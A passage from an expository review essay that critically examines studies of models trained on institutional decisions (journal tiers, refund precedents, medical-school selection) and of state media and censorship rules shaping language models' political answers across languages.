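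A second test asked which of two pitches was better, so models did not need to learn the thresholds between tiers. GPT-5.2, which had scored 31.0 per cent on the four tiers, was right for 78.7 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0 per cent before fine-tuning and 84.3 per cent afterwards. Models could therefore rank pitches fairly well before they were trained on the record. Training improved the ranking somewhat, but in management it may have helped more by teaching the thresholds.

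### Noisy reviewers and a consistent record

Reviewers of the same work barely agree with each other. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which the average agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance. Agreement among their own experts was 0.047. A model can still learn a great deal from thousands of decisions by such reviewers.

An invented example shows how. Half of the papers sent to a journal have some feature that reviewers slightly prefer. Each reviewer independently accepts 60 per cent of the papers with the feature and 40 per cent of those without it. Two reviewers of the same paper then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and chance alone would give 50 per cent. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is

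κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.52 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.04

This is about as low as the agreement among the management experts. But in a record of 4,000 papers with one decision each, the difference in acceptance rates would be 20 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 17 to 23. A model that has learned only this preference predicts a reviewer's decision correctly 60 per cent of the time, while a second reviewer predicts it 52 per cent of the time. The model does better because it applies the shared preference without the noise in individual decisions, which doesn't require understanding the papers any better than the reviewers do.

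Averaging over many decisions cancels out only the differences between reviewers. A prejudice that most of them share remains, and a model can learn it as easily as a shared standard of quality. St George's wanted a program that was more consistent than its selectors, but such a program also applies the penalty for a foreign name to every applicant who has one.

The reviewers also disagreed partly about thresholds. The management experts' agreement rose from 0.047 to 0.307 on a measure that counts neighbouring tiers as partial agreement. Gong and colleagues conclude that the experts roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. The journals' boundaries are more uniform in the record because the researchers assigned one tier to each journal and gave every article in it that label.

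Some of the record's consistency comes from where authors submit their work, rather than from reviewers' judgments. Authors send work on farming to a journal of agricultural economics, for example, and that choice determines the tier. A field's record can therefore be very predictable even if its reviewers agree only on what belongs in which journal.

### Confidence, later papers and reasoning

A model's confidence here is the probability it gives to the tier it chooses. In all 24 fine-tuned models, average confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Accuracy averaged 94.6 per cent on the tenth of articles where each model was most confident, although this tenth contains only 12 articles in management and 20 in each other field. The experts' confidence had no detectable relation to whether they were right.

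Gong and colleagues suggest using the models for triage, with quick decisions on cases where the model is confident and human review of the rest. The models' probabilities are less reliable than the ranking. For GPT-4.1-nano, they differed from actual accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. In management, where Qwen3-4B was the most accurate model, its probabilities differed by 36 points.

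To see how long the learned standards last, the researchers trained another management model on articles from 2015 to 2020. It was right for 46.7 per cent of the recent articles, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same model trained on newer articles. It also chose the top tier about 50 per cent more often than it should have. Gong and colleagues think the standards stayed the same but the bar rose, which in a decision policy means the same weights with a higher threshold. A tester could check this by making the older model stricter until it chose each tier equally often. If accuracy then returned to about 58 per cent, the threshold would explain the loss. If not, changes in the popular topics or the smaller training set (3,368 examples against 4,479) would be more likely explanations.

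They also used reinforcement learning to train models that reason in writing before naming a tier. These models scored 40.3 per cent in management, well below the 55.0 to 59.2 per cent of the directly fine-tuned models. The researchers take this as a sign that scientific taste is tacit, meaning people can exercise it without being able to explain it.

Two details of the experiment weaken this interpretation. First, the training reward was 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. If all four tiers are equally likely, a model that guesses a middle tier receives 0.40 on average, compared with 0.325 for guessing the top or bottom one. The training therefore encouraged middle answers, but the test gave credit only for exact ones. Second, the researchers averaged the scores of eight sampled answers for the reasoning models but used the single most probable answer for the others. A model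 that gives the right tier a probability of 0.6 scores 60 per cent on average on that article under the first method and 100 per cent under the second.

A separate comparison is more convincing. Across all eight fields, GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning scored 31.2 per cent with extended reasoning and 32.3 per cent without it. Taking the majority of its eight reasoned answers did not improve the score. Reasoning alone was evidently not enough for the model to work out these journals' standards.

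### Did the models learn to judge quality?

Each paper gets its tier from the journal that published it, so a model can predict the tier from the paper's topic without judging the idea. The journal lists make this easy in some fields, including psychology, where the fine-tuned models did best. Psychology's bottom tier includes *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* and the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. The second tier has only four journals, among them *Psychological Methods* and the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*. Two of the four journals in the top tier mainly publish reviews of earlier research, which are easy to recognise from a summary.

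The errors in economics support the same conclusion. On a scale of quality, the middle tiers should be the hardest to identify because each has a neighbour on both sides, and in management they were. But in economics, the best model was right 97 per cent of the time when it chose the third tier and 48 per cent when it chose the second. The third tier includes specialist journals on economic history, health economics and population. The second mixes leading specialist journals with general ones, and the top tier consists of the five most prestigious general journals. The model seems to have separated subjects well but had much more trouble with the two highest levels of prestige.

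Surface features might still explain the results. Gong and colleagues argue that they cannot, because models without fine-tuning score close to chance, but those models have not seen which features go with which label. A simple program that counts words would also score at chance (25 per cent) before training and could do much better afterwards. When the researchers described the tiers to leading models by naming lists of journals, the models matched pitches to journals by style and topic. The researchers excluded this version from the main comparison as a leak, but fine-tuning can teach the same association without naming a journal.

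The researchers' checks deal better with style. One language model rewrote every article as a pitch in the same format, which removes much of the difference in writing quality. The researchers also tested the management models on versions of 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1 fell from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, so it did not depend much on the full pitch. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent. But even the short version includes the topic, and the researchers instructed the rewriting model to use the original authors' exact terminology. The full pitches also contain more detail about methods than the paper's main text suggests, since one of the paper's examples mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners.

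Another problem with judging untested ideas this way is that the pitches come from published articles, which reviewers and editors have already had a chance to change. If a leading journal makes authors state a grander theoretical contribution, the model can learn to recognise that kind of statement, which a researcher with a new idea has not yet been asked to make.

Tests in other fields offer some evidence on whether the models learned topics. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned only on management, averaged 37.9 per cent in the other seven fields, and the three smaller models averaged 32.4 to 33.3 per cent. At their best, models trained on the field being tested averaged 65.3 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no such training, averaged 34.3 per cent over all eight fields. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to management. This fits the idea that they learned topics, but fields may also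 have different standards of quality.

A better check would leave all of one journal's articles out of the training data and then test the model on them. A model that had learned a standard should still place them in roughly the right tier. Another check would compare articles on the same topic from different tiers. Gong and colleagues report neither check, and they have no baseline that predicts the tier from topic alone. They flagged journals that belong mainly to another discipline, such as two tourism journals listed under sociology, and mention checks that exclude these journals, but give no results.

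None of the checks addresses the missing rejections. The record shows where an article appeared, but not which journals rejected it or whether its authors submitted it to a better one. For example, there might be 100 papers on each of two topics, all equally good. If authors send 80 of the first group and 20 of the second to a top journal that accepts a fifth of the papers it receives on either topic, it will publish 16 on the first topic and 4 on the second. A model trained only on publications would learn that the first topic is worth more, although the editors treated the two alike.

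Gong and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect prediction of tier would not measure merit. For example, their lists place *Regulation & Governance* in the second tier as a journal of public administration but in the third as a journal of political science, so the same article would get a different label depending on the field it was assigned to. They also warn that their models may inherit known biases towards modest extensions of earlier work and towards the dominant schools of thought.

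The study shows that a model can learn a lot about how a field sorts its work from a few thousand past outcomes. That may be enough for an institution that wants a model to reproduce its sorting, but the model may misjudge a good idea on a topic that the field's leading journals rarely publish.

### Past cases in the prompt

Instead of fine-tuning a model, an institution can put similar past cases in the prompt. Gong and colleagues did not try this because they feared that the examples would add noise from the quality of the writing and the research. But the labels they used for fine-tuning contain the same noise.

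Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied how past cases affect a model's decisions about refunds and insurance claims. The model received a written policy, a request and three earlier cases. The main experiment used 65 requests under nine paraphrased real policies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved each request on some attempts and denied it on others. For each request, one researcher wrote three near-copies whose facts supported approval and three whose facts supported denial. The researchers then varied the recorded decisions separately from the facts, so that some cases carried the wrong decision.

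DeepSeek approved the requests at these rates:

| Decision recorded for the three past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The approval rate was 55.1 per cent without any past cases. Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised it by an average of 41.7 points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with ones that deserved denial. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the corresponding changes were +32.7 and −21.0 points.

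Much of this table matches how a lawyer would reason. The approval rate is highest when the company has approved weaker requests, which implies that it ought to approve this one too, and lowest when it has denied stronger requests, which implies that it ought to deny this one. This reasoning depends on recorded decisions, but the facts of the other requests had a similar effect without them. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may respond to what the request lacks compared with the stronger cases, or that strong cases may lead it to apply a stricter standard.

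To check whether the facts made the decisions more accurate, three people judged 40 of the requests without seeing the past cases. Approval was lower when requests appeared next to the strong cases than next to the weak ones, by 24.6 points for requests these people would approve and 23.3 points for requests they would deny. The effect was therefore not just a correction of mistaken approvals.

Only two cells of the table apply to an office with accurate records: "approve" with facts that support approval, and "deny" with facts that support denial. The approval rates in these cells, 44.1 and 28.7 per cent, are both below the 55.1 per cent without past cases. Adding correct precedents of either kind would therefore make this model stricter on close calls, which the office probably would not intend.

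The past cases in this experiment resembled the request far more than most precedents would. When the researchers instead used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 to 9.0 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The effect of the facts shrank less, from −29.0 to −22.3 points. Less similar cases may therefore pass on little of how the institution decided while still shifting the outcome. For requests outside the selected close calls, the recorded decisions had an effect of only 4 points when the cases again came from another request.

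Wrong records also affect new decisions. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions in a store of past cases. They then had a model decide each retrieved case afresh before showing it. Deciding the cases afresh reduced their planned measure of the error by an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, short of their goal of 70 per cent. A later analysis suggests that the method removed most of the harm from the reversed decisions but added new mistakes.

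Fine-tuning on thousands of past decisions can teach a model how much a fact usually counts, which three precedents in a prompt cannot do. But an office can correct a bad precedent in a prompt immediately, while removing its influence from a fine-tuned model may require new training. Neither study measured cue weights (how much each fact counts toward a decision), so it is still unclear which method would bring a model closer to an institution's policy as well as to its answers.

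### What the record leaves out

A list of facts and outcomes omits the reasons for the decisions. Lowry and Macpherson discuss how selectors might say they avoid doctors with foreign names because they fear their English is poor. They call this an inefficient way of testing English, and add that everyone who applied to St George's on the standard form would have had a good command of the language. A selector with this worry should stop penalising a foreign name once the applicant proves fluent, but a selector who dislikes foreigners would continue. If the files don't record fluency, the two selectors can leave identical records, and a model trained on either set will penalise the name.

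Some of the missing information concerns people who never became a case. Lowry and Macpherson point out that the share of minority students at a school means little without their share among applicants, which nobody could find out at the time. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form. But even a complete file of applications omits people who did not apply because they expected to be rejected. Court judgments similarly omit disputes that the parties settle. If parties settle the obvious disputes, a model trained on judgments is trained mostly on close cases and may do poorly when a court uses it to sort every new complaint.

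The procedure is also missing from the record. In the contract example, the voting method matters only when the judges' findings split in a particular way, and a record without each judge's findings can't show that split. A model trained on such a record might match the court in nearly every ordinary case but have no basis for deciding cases with that split. Journal tiers are even less informative because they include neither the reviewers' votes nor the editor's reasons for overruling them.

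Members of a panel can also object to a decision, which a single score does not allow. The Commission recommended that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. At St George's, the program had replaced the whole panel at the first stage, so no human selector could have made an exception for the applicants it rejected.

Once a model makes an institution's decisions, those decisions become part of the record on which later models may be trained. Gong and colleagues recommend retraining their models regularly on recent publications, but if journals used such models to reject papers quickly, the recent publications would partly reflect the models' earlier decisions. By 1982, Franglen's program made all the first-stage decisions at St George's. A new program built from the files of the following years could have matched its decisions almost perfectly, but the match would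 have been no evidence of what a human selector would have done.

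## State media and national institutions in models in use

Someone deliberately used the records from St George's and the journals to build a program or train a model. A government can influence models without anyone making such a choice, because developers collect text from the web and some governments control much of what people publish there. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this has already happened to the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. They present six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries, and acknowledge that none is decisive on its own.

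### Scripted news in a training corpus

China's Publicity Department writes articles and directs newspapers to print them. Earlier research identified 530,694 newspaper articles that probably originated this way. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the collection state-coordinated media. In their first study, they searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages.

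They compared documents by cosine, as Weller and Barkett did with cue weights, but used counts of five-word sequences. Two documents matched if the cosine was at least 0.2. For example, an article with 100 different five-word sequences matches a web page with 400 if they share 40, because 40/√(100 × 400) = 0.2. A page can therefore match even if it repeats less than half of an article among other material. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Just above the threshold, they judged that in 86 and 95 per cent of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

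About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the name, while for documents about football and the weather it was close to the average. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every official site would keep most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

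Waight and colleagues point out that documents matching state media text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares state media text copied anywhere on the web with pages hosted on one site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13 per cent of documents, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1.

A page can match a scripted article without having copied it, because officials, journalists and companies in China use the same standard phrases. The researchers think the spread of this language explains more of the matches than direct reprinting does. Their count also misses censorship, since nobody can search a corpus for criticism that censors removed. Only OpenAI and Anthropic know how closely their own training data resemble CulturaX.

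### Slogans that commercial models complete

The second study therefore looked for traces in the models, using a looser version of the prefix test. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and another 1,000 that are typical of the other text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. This is a demanding comparison, because the published examples of ordinary phrases are mostly website disclaimers, which appear on a great many pages. The rates were considerably higher when the team later repeated the test on newer models.

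The researchers accepted near misses. In one, the original phrase describes countries that want to keep their independence, but the model wrote that they want to keep their distinctive culture. A more serious problem is that the phrases are slogans, such as the standard formula that introduces Xi Jinping's thought. A model could have learned them from speeches, school materials or foreign reports without being trained on a single scripted article. Waight and colleagues therefore also tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripts, and report that models could reproduce some of them. The study is good evidence that the models were trained on this kind of text, but it is not evidence about their opinions, since a model can recite a slogan and still criticise the party that wrote it.

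### Training a model on scripted news

For the third study, Waight and colleagues trained a model on state media themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, because it had seen very little Chinese text. Separate copies went through continued pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

| Documents | What they share with the scripted news |
|---|---|
| Scripted news | – |
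| Other news from state-controlled media | Topic, year and length |
| CulturaX pages without state-coordinated text | Length |

The researchers then fine-tuned all copies on the same English instructions. They asked them 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama 2 model with the fine-tuning alone. The model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

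All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese web text in general. The comparison with other state-controlled news is more informative, because those articles cover the same events and also come from controlled newspapers. Scripted news had a stronger effect than the other state news, which suggests that the wording of the scripts matters as well as their subjects. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on 64,000 CulturaX pages answered yes. The model trained on as many articles from other state news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on as many scripted articles called China a democratic country.

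The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. If every answer became very slightly more favourable, the figure would be 100 per cent. It therefore doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the answers praised the government.

The result is also hard to extrapolate to commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the new articles came last in its training, when text probably affects a model most. A commercial corpus mixes scripted news with a vast amount of other text, and a source that is too rare may have no effect. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their training resembles a company's, but they did repeat the experiment with Llama 3.1.

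Training on scripts in simplified Chinese, the writing system of mainland China, also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones. If commercial models learn in the same way, the influence of state media should appear as a difference between their Chinese and English answers.

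### The same question in two languages

Outsiders cannot retrain GPT-4o without its Chinese news, but they can ask it the same question in Chinese and in English. Both answers come from the same parameters, so the model's size, developer and training budget cannot explain a difference between them. Anything that differs between the languages could still explain it, including their speakers' opinions and the amount of post-training in each. The comparison also has no neutral baseline. If the Chinese answer is more favourable to the government, the Chinese text may be too positive or the English text too negative.

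Waight and colleagues preregistered the first part of their fourth study. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so both were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the one more favourable to China without knowing where either answer came from. On average, 75.3 per cent of them chose the answer to the Chinese question. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, which is no different from guessing.

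They then extended the test to 828 questions about six countries, using GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. On questions about China, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Correcting these figures against human judgements changed them little. The gap was wider in each company's larger model, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

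On questions about other countries, answers in Chinese were not consistently more favorable to Britain or the United States, so the models are not simply more polite in Chinese. Several models were more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. China's state media could have produced this pattern, and so could the ordinary views of people who write in Chinese.

For the fifth study, the researchers used questions that people had really asked instead of writing their own. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese, so the gap did not arise just because the researchers had written questions likely to produce one. The study is weak evidence of how often people encounter the gap, however. In a sample of Chinese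 political requests from WildChat, only 30 per cent asked for information or opinions. Half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and the person asking may well have wanted the official line.

### Thirty-seven countries

If media control has this effect, the effect should also appear outside China. The sixth study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its national language, so one government has a large influence on what people publish in that language. Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. They measured media control with the World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders.

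The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its national language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models answered about equally favourably in both languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The pattern held with other measures of press freedom and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It did not appear in questions about the United States and China, so the languages of less free countries don't make a model more favourable to governments in general.

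The study has many thousands of answers but only 37 countries, which are not independent cases. Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, for example, are neighbours with a shared Soviet past. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online. A model that has read little in a language may give vague answers about local politics, and a judge may rate a vague answer as more favourable than an informed one. Comparing countries with similar amounts of online text but different degrees of press freedom would help rule out this explanation.

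*Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, extends the study to nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports the same relationship. Unlike the paper, it excludes every question that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent. If DeepSeek refused mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers are poor evidence of how it treats governments.

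DeepSeek also exposes a more basic limit of comparing languages. According to *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, DeepSeek V4 Pro favours China in both languages, so the gap between them is small. A tester who looked only at the gap would conclude that the model had hardly any leaning. The page therefore also compares models with each other in the same language and puts every combination of model and language on one scale, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

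P(A more favourable than B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B, which a computer estimates from all the comparisons. Suppose one model has a strength of 4 in both Chinese and English, and another has 2 in Chinese and 1 in English. The first model has no language gap, since its Chinese answer is more favourable than its English one half the time. The second model's Chinese answer is more favourable than its English one two times out of three. But when both models answer in English, the first model's answer is more favourable 80 per cent of the time.

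### Do languages carry experience of institutions?

State media mostly praise the government, but people who live under it may also convey in their writing that officials expect bribes and that complaining is useless. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether language models pick up this kind of experience. If people with unreliable courts and officials write about bribery as a reasonable way to cope, a model might judge bribery more leniently in their language.

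Six models rated how acceptable the behaviour in short stories was, on a scale from 1 to 5, in nine languages. The languages ranged from Danish to Bengali, whose speakers' countries score 89 and 23 on an index where a higher score means less perceived corruption. In 15 stories, the right answer might depend on how well institutions work, as with bribery, tax evasion or reporting an employer. Nine others concerned private matters, such as lying to a friend.

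Study 1 found no support for the theory, which predicts that ratings will differ more between languages for stories about institutions than for private ones. Powdthavee measured the difference on each story as the standard deviation of the languages' average ratings. It averaged 0.188 for the stories about institutions and 0.200 for the private ones. Nor did ratings reliably differ more between languages whose countries have very different institutions. The choice of language explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in ratings.

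Powdthavee suspected that the stories had been too blunt. If a story states outright that officials are corrupt, post-training may lead a model to give the same careful answer in every language. Study 2 therefore added a vaguer version of each story about institutions. In one explicit story, a driver pays a police officer because contesting a false charge is "costly, time-consuming, and rarely successful". In the vaguer version, some challenges succeed and others don't.

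The main prediction, registered in advance, was that languages would differ more on the vague stories than on the explicit ones. The average standard deviation was 0.180 for the vague stories and 0.148 for the explicit ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .086). Compared with the private stories, languages differed significantly more on the vague stories (p = .007) but not on the explicit ones (p = .142). Powdthavee takes these two results as a sign that explicit wording suppresses the differences between languages. But a significant result for the vague stories and a non-significant one for the explicit stories don't show that the two kinds of story differ from each other. The direct comparison tests that, and its result was not significant.

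Translation may also have widened the gap. The models read the vague stories only in direct translation, while the ratings for the explicit and private stories average a direct translation and a freer version. Averaging partly cancels out odd wording in either version. If each version had its own random error of the same size, averaging two would shrink that error by 29 per cent, and the explicit stories' figure is only 18 per cent lower than the vague stories'. But the freer versions varied more in Study 1, which would counteract this effect. Repeating the analysis with direct translations alone would show whether translation widened the gap, and the data for it already exist.

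### The Chinese exception

The theory also predicts that the models' ratings should differ more between languages whose countries have less similar institutions. For each of the 36 pairs formed by the nine languages, Powdthavee calculated the distance between the countries' institutions, using indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, and compared it with the difference in the models' ratings. A Mantel test shuffles the languages many times to see how often chance alone produces as strong a correlation. For the vague stories, the correlation was 0.158 (p = .206), so there was no reliable link.

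The pairs that included Chinese did not fit the pattern. Danish and Chinese had the most different institutions but almost the same ratings, while Chinese and Hindi had similar institutions and very different ratings. Without Chinese, the correlation rose to 0.517 and became significant (p = .033). Powdthavee offers reasons for treating Chinese as a special case, such as the Western values that other researchers have found in models' Chinese answers. But Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the results, and any of the nine languages could have been left out. A simple correction for this multiplies the p-value by nine, giving 0.30. Powdthavee calls the result a hypothesis for future research.

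One registered prediction did hold with all nine languages. The link with institutional distance was stronger for the vague stories than for the explicit ones (p = .036). However, the formula for this p-value treats the 36 language pairs as independent, although each language appears in eight of them. Much of the difference also comes from the negative correlation for the explicit stories (−0.277), which the theory doesn't explain, because suppression should have brought it to about zero.

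The paper's abstract makes these results sound stronger than they are. It reports that differences between languages increased compared with the private stories, but omits that the main comparison was not statistically significant. It also states that the differences tracked real institutions "with one theoretically informative exception". A reader could easily take this to mean that the study found a link across nine languages with one outlier, but there was no significant link in the full set of nine.

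### Rules for Chinese developers

A model can also favour a government because its developer has to obey that government. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values" and developers to register their services before release. Developers had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS.

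In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

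Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the training text mattered. But the language made much less difference than the model's country of origin, so Pan and Xu think training data alone cannot explain the Chinese models' refusals. On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller.

That last check is weaker than it looks because Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by making sure that information about it was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. The sensitive topics are therefore often the ones that Chinese web text leaves out, and a model trained on that text might do badly on them without any rule from its developer. But a model whose training text omits a dissident is more likely to invent an answer than to refuse, so the refusals are stronger evidence of a developer's rule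 than the wrong answers are. The version of ChatGLM they tested also fits this explanation, since it predates the regulations and refused least, though it is only one model. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals.

These rules don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they cannot directly explain why GPT-4o and Claude are more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese. They probably help explain DeepSeek's answers. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of their questions. One would expect a rule that applies to every answer to produce a leaning just as strong in English, although DeepSeek may also have been trained on more Chinese text.

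A developer's rule may affect moral judgements too. In Study 1, Powdthavee found that DeepSeek judged the Chinese stories about institutions more strictly than four Western models did, with an average acceptability rating of 2.36 compared with their 2.84. The difference was smaller in English, at 2.71 compared with 2.94. Powdthavee attributes this to political content rules, which is plausible because the stories involve corruption and protest. However, the ratings alone cannot show whether the cause is a rule or different training text.

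### Post-training and ordinary opinion

Post-training is a more serious alternative explanation for the American models. Developers do much of it in English, and it may teach a model to mention both praise and criticism of a government. If this habit carries over only partly to Chinese, the English answers will be more critical even if the model started with the same leaning in both languages. Post-training cannot explain the third study's result, because every copy of Llama 2 had the same fine-tuning. Nobody outside the companies can rule it out for the commercial models in the other studies. With an open model, a tester could ask the base version and the versions saved during post-training the same questions to see when the gap appears.

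The gap could also arise because Chinese speakers are more favourable to their government than English speakers are, for reasons unrelated to scripts. The CulturaX pages in the third study were meant to represent ordinary Chinese text, and they too made Llama 2 more favourable. But those pages come from a censored web, where some would-be critics of the government kept quiet and censors deleted what others wrote. Removing scripted phrases from a corpus doesn't restore the missing criticism, so the experiment cannot measure what ordinary opinion would have been without the state.

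Comparing two communities that share a language but not a government comes closer to an answer. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English. People in Taiwan and Hong Kong write in traditional characters. If the Chinese language or a shared culture produced the favourable tone, answers in simplified and traditional Chinese should be about equally favourable. If mainland media produced it, the simplified answers should be more favourable. In the third study, though, training on scripts in simplified Chinese also affected answers in traditional Chinese. Equally favourable answers could therefore mean either that the government had no influence or that its influence had reached both, so more favourable answers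 in simplified Chinese would be the more informative result.

Together, the six studies make it likely that state media have influenced commercial models. State media text is in open corpora, the models can reproduce its slogans, and training on it has the predicted effect. It is still unknown how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers comes from state media. Powdthavee's results give much less support to the idea that models absorb a population's experience of its institutions.

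### Tone or decision policy

None of the six studies shows that a model has adopted a government's way of deciding. The judges chose the answer that "reflects more positively" on a country, so a model could pass every test by adding a little praise to each answer. In a decision policy, that would change the constant. The researchers did not include cases with varied facts in their questions, so the answers cannot be used to estimate cue weights.

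A researcher could test the policy by giving a model invented applications to hold a demonstration and asking, in Chinese and in English, whether the authorities should allow each one. The applications would vary in the number of participants, whether they criticise the government, and whether the organisers gave notice. If the model refused more applications in Chinese whatever the facts, its threshold for approval would be higher in Chinese. If criticism of the government counted heavily against an application in Chinese and hardly at all in English, the model would be weighing the facts differently in the two languages. The researcher would still need real decisions by Chinese authorities to find out whether they weigh the facts as the model does in Chinese.

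Powdthavee's vague and explicit stories come closer to such a test because they change how likely a complaint is to succeed. A model trained on more text that reflects experience of bad institutions should respond differently to that change. But the published analysis compares how widely the languages' ratings spread, so it doesn't show whether the likelihood of success affects a model's ratings more in some languages or the model is simply more lenient in them. The paired stories also differ in several phrases at once, so a new experiment would have to change only the likelihood of success.

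Scripted news praises leaders and reports meetings, but unlike some other official text, it rarely describes a case with its facts and outcome. By Waight and colleagues' count, 1.65 per cent of the simplified Chinese documents in CulturaX come from government or court websites. The court judgments among them could teach a model how Chinese judges weigh evidence, but nobody has tested this. The researchers did run a small study of 41 official vaccination schedules in over 59 countries, and they conclude that institutions other than state media also influence models, especially where a language is spoken mainly in one country. Vaccination schedules are actual rules, but a model can repeat them from memory. To show that it had learned how a health ministry decides, the model would have to predict the ministry's recommendation for a new vaccine from facts such as the severity of the disease and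 the side effects.
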